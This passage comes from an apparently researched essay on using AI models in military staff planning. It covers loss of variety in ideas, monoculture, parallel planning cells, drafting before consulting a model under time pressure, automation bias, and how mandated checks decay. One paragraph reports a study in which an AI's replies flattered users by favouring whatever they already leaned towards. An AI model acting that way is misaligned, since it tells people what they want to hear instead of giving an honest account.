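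Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that groups benefited from members influencing one another when everyone had about equal influence. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group drifted towards that person's view, whether or not it was right. A model that every planner consults is in much the same central position.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines how the loss of variety grows as more people use the same AI. Online participants proposed explanations for strange events, such as stars vanishing one by one, or wrote very short stories. With a single model, the work generally got better but more alike as a larger share of participants used it. Variety fell most when people copied the model's answer.

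In the same experiment, when the AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the final answer, their explanations were more varied than those of people working alone, but their stories were slightly less varied. When the AI drew on five models and a range of personas, variety was sometimes highest when only part of the group used it. The researchers formed these mixed groups afterwards by combining answers from people who had worked separately, as a headquarters with parallel cells would.

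The wider evidence is consistent with this but limited. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that working with generative AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect but one based on only six comparisons. In a word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), 86 percent of guesses were unique when people played alone, 58 percent in mixed groups and 37 percent in groups of AIs. The AI groups kept guessing similar words even though their scores were low. Some of the variety in human guesses may have been noise.

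In chess, as in war, an opponent can exploit predictable play. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports a study of 52,000 players in which feedback from AI analysis improved individual performance but led players to similar opening moves.

The loss of variety can be avoided. A 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received AI ideas produced more similar stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from varied AI personas and found no significant increase in similarity. With only 97 stories, the repeat could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as the original. A cell that uses the model could therefore ask it to plan as several people, such as a cautious engineer and an aggressive cavalry officer.

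Convergence can also mean that people have learned something true. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on economic decisions, then let some of them chat with an AI. The AI's replies favoured whatever the person already leaned towards, yet the chat brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Two officers who consult the model separately may therefore agree more afterwards for good reasons, but a headquarters that hears only that they agree can't tell whether the reasons are good.

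### Do different models count as different cells?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, warns against trying to save staff by giving each cell a different company's model. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus, and their errors correlated at 0.77. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

The 0.77 correlation is less alarming than it looks. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster a similar error. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered "40 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with people also comes from other research on different questions, so 0.77 should not go into the formula for two cells.

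A test of newer models suggests that they do differ in useful ways. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 review one another's forecasts on 202 questions. Accuracy improved by about 4 percent when the three had the same information. Three copies of one model gained nothing from the same exercise. Two cells using different models are therefore probably better than two using the same one, but in both arrangements a model influences every plan.

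Hardly anyone has compared whole planning teams with and without AI. *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026) did so in software development. The AI alone identified 4 risks to the project, a human team identified 11, and a team that had to review the AI's list and find what it had missed identified 13. The human team concentrated on risks it remembered from recent projects and overlooked one that later materialised. The ranking could easily change in another project because the counts are so small. Still, the overlooked risk illustrates that planners without a model also miss things, which the cell with the model may catch.

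### Algorithmic monoculture and the doctrine that came before it

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that decisions can get worse overall when many institutions adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. This is known as "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single variety, which can let one disease destroy a whole crop. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) extends the idea to command, arguing that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that armed forces need to recognise novelty, deception and surprise.

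The danger would extend beyond a single staff. Normally, a corps headquarters might notice a bad assumption in a division's plan. But if both have asked the same model where the enemy reserve will go, the corps may take the division's mistake as confirmation of its own. An enemy with access to a similar model could also ask it what an American staff would probably do. Both are plausible, but Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue from theory and do not measure how alike AI-assisted plans are.

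One reply is that military planning was already a monoculture. Sookermany and Slensvik (2026) draw on their teaching at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They report that student teams following standard procedures often converge quickly on similar courses of action and similar views of the enemy's centre of gravity (its main source of strength). These plans look sound, but teams that spent longer on the problem, asking for instance what keeps the enemy fighting, sometimes reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve.

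These teachers give no figures, but experiments elsewhere also show that people make the same mistakes without talking to each other. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosing cancer without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time. A majority vote raised this to 70.5 percent, but would have raised it to 75.6 percent if their errors had been independent. AI help during the task made their remaining errors less alike, the opposite of what the monoculture argument predicts.

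A model's reasoning also has something in common with that of the people who use it. Spiro found that models were overconfident on much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT existed, although the comparison covered only five topics. A military model trained on field manuals will share some tendencies with officers who studied them.

The reply weakens the claim that AI would create the problem, but it doesn't make the problem smaller. Sookermany and Slensvik themselves expect AI built around one planning logic to reinforce the convergence. The reply also implies that removing the model won't make a cell independent if both cells fill in the same template. The second cell needs to approach the task differently. For example, it could start by planning the defence of the river as the enemy commander, and only then look for a crossing.

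### Rival teams before AI

In Project Solarium in 1953, President Eisenhower had three rival teams each develop a different strategy towards the Soviet Union and present it to him. He assigned each team its position in advance, so they could not all settle on the same answer. The resulting policy drew mainly on the case for containment, with parts of the other two.

The Team B exercise of 1976 went less well. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts write their own assessments of Soviet strategic forces from the same intelligence the agency's analysts had. Two panels, on missile accuracy and air defence, caused little controversy. A third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions.

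The panel's supporters could point out that the agency had underestimated Soviet missile deployments in earlier years. But several of the panel's estimates proved far too high. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have some 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the real number. It also suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a new system for detecting submarines, though it had found no evidence of one.

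The Senate intelligence committee later criticised the choice of members, who were known for their hawkish views. The panel was independent of the CIA, but its members' views made its conclusion predictable. A headquarters would repeat this mistake if it chose officers who distrust AI for the cell without the model. When the two sides met, the CIA sent fairly junior analysts to face senior figures such as Paul Nitze, and by most accounts the analysts performed poorly. An arbiter should therefore read both plans before hearing a briefing on either.

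Most of the evidence for red teams comes from individual cases. In the Millennium Challenge war game of 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the opposing force and sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. As at Central Command, the people whose ideas were being tested decided what to do with the criticism.

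Controlled experiments with business students are more encouraging. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan reported in 1986 that groups made better recommendations when half the members criticised the other half's plan or developed an opposing one than when everyone sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and with each other.

The simplest precedent is the nominal group, whose members work alone before someone pools their ideas. In 1958, Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block found that four people working separately produced nearly twice as many different ideas as four people brainstorming together. Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich found in 2010 that people who worked alone and then met had more and better ideas than those who worked together throughout. Both studies used short tasks, but their results support the basic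 sequence of planning separately and comparing later.

### The price in planners

Doubling a division's nine-post plans cell would take nine more officers, who would have to come from current operations or from planning the next phase. Few headquarters could do this for every order. Splitting the existing cell would leave four or five officers in each half, too few to cover every speciality properly.

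The smallest version is one officer without access to the model. Suppose she misses the soft riverbed 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the main cell. If her misses are independent of the cell's, both miss it 18 percent of the time. That is an improvement of 12 points from one person's work, compared with 21 from a whole second cell. But if the correlation between her misses and the cell's is 0.5, almost all of the improvement disappears. Her value therefore depends on staying out of the main cell's discussions until she has finished.

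The officer will also be outnumbered when she presents her view. *More Isn't Always Better* describes Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong answer in 37 percent of trials, even though the right answer was obvious. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) recommends including a dissenting member to protect against early consensus, but notes that most of the evidence on mixed human and AI groups comes from small, short studies. The officer should submit her work in writing, directly to the chief of staff, who should raise it whether or not she speaks.

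A staff could also narrow the second cell's task. Three officers might spend two hours listing assumptions and sketching one course of action, without working out the supply plan or the artillery schedule. They would have no finished plan to offer the commander, but they could still show that the main cell had never considered the ford.

A full parallel cell makes most sense for major decisions that are hard to reverse and when there are days to plan, such as choosing where to make the main crossing in a campaign. The headquarters should set in advance which decisions qualify. Otherwise it will tend to skip the second cell when the first is confident, even though confidence is poor evidence that a team has missed nothing.

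Exercises would show whether the cells differ enough to justify running both. Suppose the organisers plant 20 flaws in the scenario, each cell misses 6, and 4 of those are the same. Both cells then miss the same 20 percent of the flaws, compared with the 9 percent expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.5. One exercise gives only a rough estimate, but over several a headquarters could learn how independent its second cell is of the first.

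## Drafting first when planning time is short

Staff-first drafting takes time, whereas a parallel cell requires additional officers. In the most relevant experiment, people who first worked unaided tended to do better when they had plenty of time and worse when they had little.

### A third for the headquarters, two-thirds for its units

Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters spends no more than a third of the time before an operation on its own planning and leaves the rest for its subordinate units to plan, rehearse and get into position. In *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, Perez (2025) gives the example of a company commander who has one hour to finish his plan because his unit sets off in three.

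A headquarters with 24 hours until execution therefore has 8 hours to plan. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, cites Field Manual 5-0 as proposing 30 percent of that for mission analysis and 20 percent for COA development. A budget with staff-first drafting might look like this:

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| Mission analysis | 2 h 24 min |
| Unaided COA drafting, with the model running in parallel | 45 min |
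| Comparing the two drafts | 20 min |
| Finishing the COA | 31 min |
| Everything else, including the war game and writing the order | 4 h |

The model works during the 45 minutes, so nobody has to wait for it. One officer gives the model the order and the facts about terrain and forces, saves its COA and keeps the file closed. If the staff has nothing usable after 45 minutes, it can open the model's COA and still have 51 minutes to work on it.

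Drafting and comparing would add less than 45 minutes, since a staff that started from the model's COA would still have to read, check and correct it. If that took 35 minutes, the added time would be 30 minutes, or about 6 percent of the planning time. The extra minute or so per case in the GPT-4 trial is a poor guide to how much time this would add.

The budget shrinks quickly further down, because each headquarters takes a third of what the one above has left:

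| Headquarters | Time left when the order arrives | Its planning time | Share for COA development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 24 h | 8 h | 96 min |
| Brigade | 16 h | 5 h 20 min | 64 min |
| Battalion | 10 h 40 min | 3 h 33 min | 43 min |

Drafting and comparing take 65 minutes. That fits the division's schedule, but it takes all the time the brigade has and more than the battalion has. Early warning orders help somewhat, because subordinate units can start preparing before the full order arrives.

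Many staffs already exceed their planning time. Pitts, a retired colonel who observed exercises in Germany, writes that inexperienced staffs consistently took time that belonged to their subordinates. An extra half hour for drafting first could also come from subordinates' time, or from the war game. According to Pitts, the war game usually happens in the middle of the night, and officers soon answer "no change" to every question. Even so, drafting first is not worth skipping the war game.

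A division also plans continuously. Harrell describes a daily rhythm in which approved plans go out as fragmentary orders, which are short orders that change an existing one. Spending half an hour per plan could therefore mean spending it every day.

### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested how the best moment to consult a model depends on the time available. Their 393 online participants played city council members deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had polluted the town's water. The company would help deal with the pollution if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a government brochure on the chemical, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant birthday interview with the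 company's founder. They had to write an essay explaining their decision.

About half the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to have access to a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the final third, the whole time, or not at all. The chatbot had all seven documents.

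The essay earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and judgment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost a point for each invented claim, repetition or writing error. Participants then summarised the documents from memory, rated each source and answered factual questions.

Late access closely resembles staff-first drafting. Participants worked alone for two-thirds of the time and could use the model for the rest, almost the same proportions as 45 minutes of drafting and 20 minutes of comparison.

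| Average result | Early access | Throughout | Late access | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled out of 7, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| Trustworthiness judged correctly, 30 minutes | 38% | 34% | 39% | 44% |
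| One-sidedness of arguments, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. The clearest risk in the experiment was therefore late access under a tight deadline. More than a third of the people who had 10 minutes and late access said they had made little or no use of the chatbot, and on average the group added less than one argument after it appeared.

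With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no single difference in essay scores between the groups was statistically significant. The reversal was significant, so the effect of access timing did depend on the time available. The claim in the paper's summary that early access "impaired" performance when time was sufficient is stronger than the essay scores support. The significant losses were in recalling documents and judging which sources to trust, where people who had the chatbot throughout did worse than people who never had it. Timing made no real difference to performance on the factual questions.

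The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but its standard errors imply that individual essay scores had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. On that basis, with 10 minutes, early access beat late access by about 0.67 standard deviations, and access throughout beat late access by about 0.56. With 30 minutes, late access beat early access by about 0.43 and access throughout by about 0.36. The losses in recall and in judging trustworthiness were about 0.6 and 0.5. These are all moderate effects.

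The extra 20 minutes did little to help people who started with the chatbot, which is the most worrying result for planners. Their essays improved by 0.7 points with early access and 1.2 with access throughout, compared with 3.9 for late access and 3.0 for no access. With more time, people who worked alone first found about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while those who started with it found almost none.

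Most participants had not asked the model to write the essay or make the decision. With 30 minutes, they mainly used it to check facts, clarify points and summarise documents, much as a planner might during mission analysis. Zhi and colleagues suggest that even this use anchored people by influencing which documents and ideas they pursued. Getting facts from a model may therefore be riskier than it seems if the model also selects which facts to mention.

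People who had 30 minutes and late access to the chatbot wrote essays that scored the same as those written without AI, but their arguments were less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer, and after consulting the chatbot they added an average of two arguments in its favour. People with access throughout were also less one-sided, but they made fewer arguments altogether.

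Zhi and colleagues cite two earlier studies that are consistent with the 30-minute results. People practising mathematics learned more when they tried each problem before reading a model's explanation, and writers had more original ideas when they used a model only in the second half of the task.

The essay score counts arguments and does not measure whether the decision was wise. The chatbot's replies contained many of the arguments that earned points, so hurried participants could repeat them without weighing them. A language model graded the essays, but a researcher who checked 100 of them agreed with the model on about 95 percent of the arguments.

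### What this means for a staff-first rule

On this evidence, requiring staffs to always draft first would be a mistake, but so would abandoning the practice whenever time feels short, because people who start with the model may gain little if they later get more time.

The experiment tested only two time limits, so it gives only a rough estimate of the break-even point. Early access led late access by 1.94 points at 10 minutes and trailed it by 1.26 at 30. If the difference changed steadily in between, the two would be equal at about 22 minutes. The same calculation for access throughout also gives 22 minutes, close to the 20 minutes people took without a limit. As a first guess, drafting first helps when a staff has at least as much time as it would normally take.

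Suppose a staff usually needs 90 minutes to develop a COA. The division's 96 minutes would be enough for a full draft. The battalion's 43 minutes would be about half of what it needs, as in the experiment's 10-minute condition, so it should probably use the model from the start. The brigade falls in between and might do best with a shorter form of drafting first. Few staffs are likely to know how long they need, so each would have to time itself in exercises.

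### Wrong advice against the clock

Zhi and colleagues found no errors in the chatbot's account of the documents when they tested it, so their experiment provides little evidence of what hurried people do when a model is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested that directly in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that have a tempting but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and to confidently give the tempting answer on others.

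The first of three experiments took place in a laboratory with 359 people. Those without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71 percent when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80 percent of the time. People with the chatbot were also about 12 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale.

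In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the others had as long as they liked. Everyone also did one puzzle without AI.

| Share of puzzles solved | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 47% | 33% |
| Regular AI users, AI right | 80% | 71% |
| Regular AI users, AI wrong | 20% | 12% |

Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on the AI more. Hurried people didn't consult it more often, and they followed its wrong answers about as often as people without time pressure (72 percent compared with 75). But across all three experiments combined, hurried people who consulted a faulty AI rejected its answer and solved the puzzle themselves only 6 percent of the time, about 12 points lower than without time pressure. Time pressure didn't make people trust the AI more, but it made them less able to work out a better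 answer.

A staff could face the same difficulty. An officer who notices at the last minute that the model's draft puts tanks on a soft riverbed has to replace the plan as well as reject it. If the staff has already sketched a crossing at the bridge, it can build on that sketch. The experiment did not test whether an earlier sketch helps, because nobody had to answer before consulting the AI.

Time pressure also makes an imperfect AI more useful. Based on the figures in the table, the chatbot would need to be right 44 percent of the time for regular users to match people working without AI when there is no time limit, but only 35 percent of the time when they have 30 seconds. The comparison is rough because the regular users chose to rely on the AI, while the figure for people working without AI includes everyone.

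In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and immediately learned whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for the others. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still followed more than half of the wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

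Officers in combat already have every reason to get the plan right, so feedback is probably what a headquarters could add. In an exercise, planners can get it within a day if someone tells them which of the model's errors they missed. On operations, it may come too late to help, or never.

### How much time staffs have saved

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports the clearest military comparison of planning times. At the Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students did a mission analysis the usual way, with minimal AI help. Two other students built AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and had them do the same task. One agent studied the whole order, another focused on the enemy and terrain, a third combined their work, and a fourth turned the results into a briefing.

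The human staff took about 5 hours, although the parts listed in the article add up to 5.5. The AI team took 2 hours, one to set up the agents and one to run them. In total, the human staff used around 70 hours of officers' work and the AI team used 4. Setup would take less time if the agents were reused.

However, the article rates the AI briefing at 60 percent of the human one, or 90 percent excluding slides that needed maps or diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The AI briefing's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but it left out the risk assessment because nobody had put that in the instructions. The authors rated the briefings themselves, based on a single run, and the 2 hours do not include a full human check of the results.

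In the 8-hour budget, mission analysis gets 2 hours and 24 minutes. The human staff would have needed about twice that, and the AI team would have finished with 24 minutes to spare. A headquarters with so little time will probably use the model for mission analysis, as the Marine students did. Its officers would then start their "unaided" COA from a problem statement and assumptions written by the model.

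The trial suggests a compromise in which two officers run the agents while everyone else does a shorter mission analysis by hand, focused on the problem statement, the enemy and the main assumptions. After 2 hours, the staff could open the agents' work, use it for the long lists of tasks and constraints, and compare the agents' few most important judgments with their own.

Vendors' figures are even less certain. Scale AI advertises a saving of 36 percent, which would cut 8 hours of planning to just over 5, but a headquarters should not base its timetable on an advertised figure.

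### The brigade that spoke first

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division found a quicker way for planners to set out their own ideas before AI drafts anything. Three captains from its staff describe the method in an article for the Modern War Institute. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the lead planner stood between a map and a whiteboard and talked through a complex defence for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A program transcribed everything, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order.

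The planner had built the course of action by hand with the commander and the operations officer, without asking the AI for options. The brigade therefore used AI for the writing but not for the creative step. Describing the plan aloud also left a record of the staff's concept from before any AI had put it into military prose.

For some steps, the brigade used AI before its staff had done their own work. It used AI to pull tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, which helped it send a full warning order to its battalions within an hour. Another tool drafted parts of the mission analysis, so the operations officer started from the tool's structure. Later, the executive officer had an AI generate hard questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main effort broke through 30 minutes early.

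The brigade produced three orders in the exercise, each in about 23 hours, and stayed within the one-third/two-thirds rule, so it must have had close to three days for each. The spoken briefing came in the twelfth hour of planning, when a headquarters on the 8-hour budget would already have finished. The method's 50 minutes would fit a shorter schedule, but there might not be enough time for the thinking that comes before it.

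The AI's drafts contained wrong unit names, reversed phase lines, invented control measures and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains say the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as checked. A staff could also catch such errors by comparing each paragraph of the order with the transcript of what the planner had said. The article is the participants' own account, and the exercise had no second brigade working without AI, so the time saved is their impression.

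If the staff also wants an independent COA from a model, it should keep the transcript out of that session.

### Shorter ways to go first

When a full draft won't fit, the staff can still record part of its thinking before it opens the model's COA:

| Short form | Rough time | What it records | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken concept | 20 minutes | The whole scheme | The brigade's own account |
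| Sketch and a sentence of intent | 15 minutes | Main effort, direction and purpose | An anecdote from an exercise |
| Ten silent minutes | 10 minutes | One idea from each officer | Experiments on working alone before meeting, without AI |
| Written assumptions only | 5 minutes | What the staff is taking for granted | An inconclusive test of looking for an AI's assumptions |
| Answer to one question | 1 or 2 minutes | A single estimate or choice | Several human-first experiments, with mixed results |

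Of these forms, only the answer to one question has been directly tested much, mostly on individuals making predictions or diagnoses. The times for the other forms are guesses, except those for the spoken concept and the sketch.

In Pitts's anecdote about the sketch, an airborne battalion had written its plan to seize an airfield weeks before the exercise, and the attack went badly. In the review afterwards, Pitts gave the commander and staff time to draw the plan they wished they had used. This took them 15 minutes, and he judged the new plan much better than the original. By then they had fought over the ground and knew what had gone wrong, so another staff shouldn't expect to do as well in that time. But the anecdote suggests that a staff can draw a COA quickly once it understands the problem, and that a staff short of time should cut drafting time before it cuts mission analysis.

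For the river crossing, the sentence might read, "Seize the northern bridge before the enemy reserve can reach it." That sentence and an arrow on a map are enough to reveal a disagreement with a model that recommends the ford or predicts that the reserve will stay in the south, but they wouldn't show that the two plans need different amounts of fuel.

Each officer spends ten minutes silently writing down a course of action (COA) in a few lines. This gives the staff several ideas instead of one, and a captain can write down a plan to cross at the ford before a colonel mentions the bridge. The officers then need time beyond the ten minutes to read all the COAs.

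When there are only a few minutes, writing down assumptions is the best choice, because the staff will find it harder to reconstruct later what it believed about the enemy than to draw another arrow on the map. But a list of assumptions would not help the staff think of the ford if nobody had considered it.

A headquarters could let the available time determine how much it drafts before opening the model. With at least its normal time for COA development, it would write a full draft. With between half and all of that time, it would prepare a spoken concept or a sketch. With less than half, it would only write down its assumptions. These thresholds are guesses based on one experiment about polluted water, and each staff should adjust them after its own exercises.

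The rule for when to draft first belongs in the unit's written planning procedure, because an officer under pressure can always argue that there is no time. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, warns that such procedures often stay half-written for years or become huge documents that nobody has practised. He recommends one that fits in a cargo pocket, which would still have room for a three-line rule.

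### From one person's essay to a staff's plan

Experiments with essays and puzzles test people working alone, but planners in some military units also work largely alone. Scott writes that combat often leaves a unit with one planner for a complex operation, and that other officers may plan their own parts without talking to anyone. A captain working alone on seven annexes with a chatbot is in much the same position as Zhi and colleagues' participants.

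A full staff can divide the reading, so a deadline that is tight for one person may be comfortable for nine. But the staff also has to combine what its members have learned, which takes time that a person working alone doesn't need. Nine officers can each write down their assumptions in five minutes, but agreeing on one course of action could take them the rest of the hour. Experiments on individuals may therefore be a better guide to the work officers do alone, before the AI is consulted, than to the joint draft.

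The essay experiment also differs from military planning in that participants gained nothing from finishing early, since they stayed on the task until time ran out. A headquarters that finishes its order an hour early gives its battalions another hour to rehearse, which may be worth more than a better argument in the plan. The experiment therefore probably understates the case for AI-first work when subordinate units are short of time.

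Other differences favour drafting first. Participants who worked alone had to start by reading all the documents, while a staff begins its course of action after hours of mission analysis and already knows the order. The essay could also score well as a collection of separate arguments, whereas the parts of a plan have to fit together. The recall results somewhat support the idea that officers know a plan better when they work it out themselves, although remembering a pamphlet for a few minutes is very different from remembering why a battalion is on a particular hill.

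Inexperience could be a reason for or against drafting first. According to Scott, lieutenants often fill the main posts on a battalion staff, and Pitts found that the staffs he observed were usually going through the full process for the first or second time. Such officers need more time to write their own draft, and it may be poor. But they also most need the practice, and they can get it in training, where the extra 45 minutes puts nobody in danger.

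Fatigue is harder to allow for. Perez describes leaders who have to plan within an hour or two while short of sleep and unsure where the enemy is. Volunteers at home faced nothing comparable. Tired people may write worse drafts and also check the model's drafts less carefully, and the experiments do not show which effect is larger. A staff college could find out by giving student staffs the same order with different deadlines, early in an exercise and again on the third night. Half would draft first and half would start from the model's COA, and an opposing force would then test the plans.

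## User acceptance and the decay of mandated procedures

A unit can quickly add staff-first drafting to its planning procedure, but its officers may no longer be doing it properly after dozens of orders. Most experiments on AI advice lasted a single session, so they can't show whether officers would keep up the habit. Better evidence comes from older rules, some in force for years, that required busy professionals to stop, check something and record that they had checked it.

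### What professionals say about deciding first

Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, interviewed seven eye doctors at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark and watched three of them at work. Since 2018 the hospital had used a commercial AI that outlines early signs of diabetic eye disease on photographs of the retina and labels each photograph green, yellow or red. When all of a patient's photographs were labelled green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each one instead of 15. One doctor had seen the AI give a green label to a photograph that showed a large tumour, which the AI was not designed to detect.

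Six doctors then tried a prototype that hid the AI's marks until they had entered a diagnosis. If they reported an abnormality, they had to write down their reasons before seeing the AI's assessment. If they reported no abnormality, the prototype showed them any signs of disease the AI had found, to prompt them to look again. Three doctors expected the prototype to make them more accurate but slower. The other three doubted that their accuracy could improve.

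The hospital takes five photographs of each eye, so spending 10 more seconds on each photograph would add about 100 seconds per healthy patient. Two doctors who used the labels as a shortcut objected to losing them. The other four didn't mind, mostly because they ignored the AI or already looked at the original photographs first. The rule would therefore be most inconvenient for the people whose habits it was meant to change, and a headquarters should expect its heaviest users of the model to object most.

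The doctors disliked having to write justifications, partly because they already recorded their findings in the patient's journal. They were more positive about seeing what they might have missed, which four of the six considered the most helpful part. Respect for the AI also matters. One doctor compared being corrected by this system to a janitor lecturing an executive. A military staff could reduce the objection to written justification by using products it already makes, such as the COA sketch and the running estimates, as its record.

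The Danish doctors were reacting to an hour with a prototype, and none of them used it for real patients. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, suggests that professionals in high-stakes fields may tolerate friction that consumers would not. The doctors only partly support this, since they cared about accuracy but also had a queue of patients. The same article describes a 2025 survey of 319 people who use generative AI at work, which Hao-Ping Lee conducted with Microsoft. Respondents reported relying on AI more when they lacked time or knew little about the subject. A planner would be most tempted to skip her own draft under the same conditions.

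Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make the AI seem less worthwhile, as the X-ray experiment suggested. If a staff sees little benefit in comparing its draft with the model's, it will soon stop writing its own or stop using the model's.

### How a required draft becomes empty

| What the staff does | What the file shows | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Consults the model, then writes "its own" COA | A full draft, apparently filed before the model's | Logs from every model the staff can reach |
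| Copies the draft for the last order and changes the place names | A full draft | Comparison with earlier files |
| Submits an arrow and a sentence with little thought behind them | An acceptable short draft | Asking what the plan assumes about the enemy reserve |
| Waives the rule as urgent | A signed waiver | Comparing the waivers with the time that was available |

The first of these is the most dangerous, because the staff will later compare the model's COA with a disguised copy of it, and the match will look like independent confirmation. A staff that openly starts from the model's draft at least knows it has only one opinion.

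Waivers are harder to challenge because each may be reasonable on its own. A rule that allows shorter drafts when time is short depends on an honest estimate of the time available, but the people making the estimate would also have to write the draft, which gives them a reason to underestimate.

Fatigue and workload make all of this more likely. In a 2015 study by Hengchen Dai and colleagues, electronic records of hand-washing by more than 4,000 staff in 35 hospitals showed that compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points over a 12-hour shift, and fell further when the work was more intense. An unaided draft might take 45 minutes, far longer than washing one's hands. Canter warns that uneven automation leaves interdependent teams working at very different speeds. A plans cell still drafting by hand may face added pressure from logisticians who have used a model since the order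 arrived and are waiting for it to finish.

A run of good AI drafts also weakens officers' habit of writing their own first. If the model makes a serious mistake in one draft out of ten, it still has a 12 percent chance of producing 20 sound drafts in a row (0.9²⁰), and after such a run few officers will see much point in writing their own. Some drafts that seem good may also contain mistakes nobody has noticed. A staff that checks less will find fewer mistakes, which will make the model seem more reliable.

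Laboratory studies show how reliability reduces attention. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system while doing other flight tasks. People whose system stayed at the same level of reliability, whether high or low, caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between the two levels caught about four-fifths. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

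Skill may decline too. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI for some patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. If planners lose skill in the same way, their unaided drafts will get worse and seem even less worth writing.

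### Officers who certified what they had not done

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how US Army officers cope with more requirements than they can meet. A 2002 study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Ten years later, the Army's Inspector General examined companies at 16 locations as they went through the deployment cycle. The companies could not complete every mandatory task at any of the locations, but units seldom reported falling short.

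Wong and Gerras, both retired officers, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many first insisted that they had never filed a false report, but examples usually emerged after about twenty minutes. Squads would have their smartest member take an online course nine times, so that all nine soldiers had a certificate. One unit conducted its quarterly sexual assault training by radioing "Don't touch girls" to its platoons.

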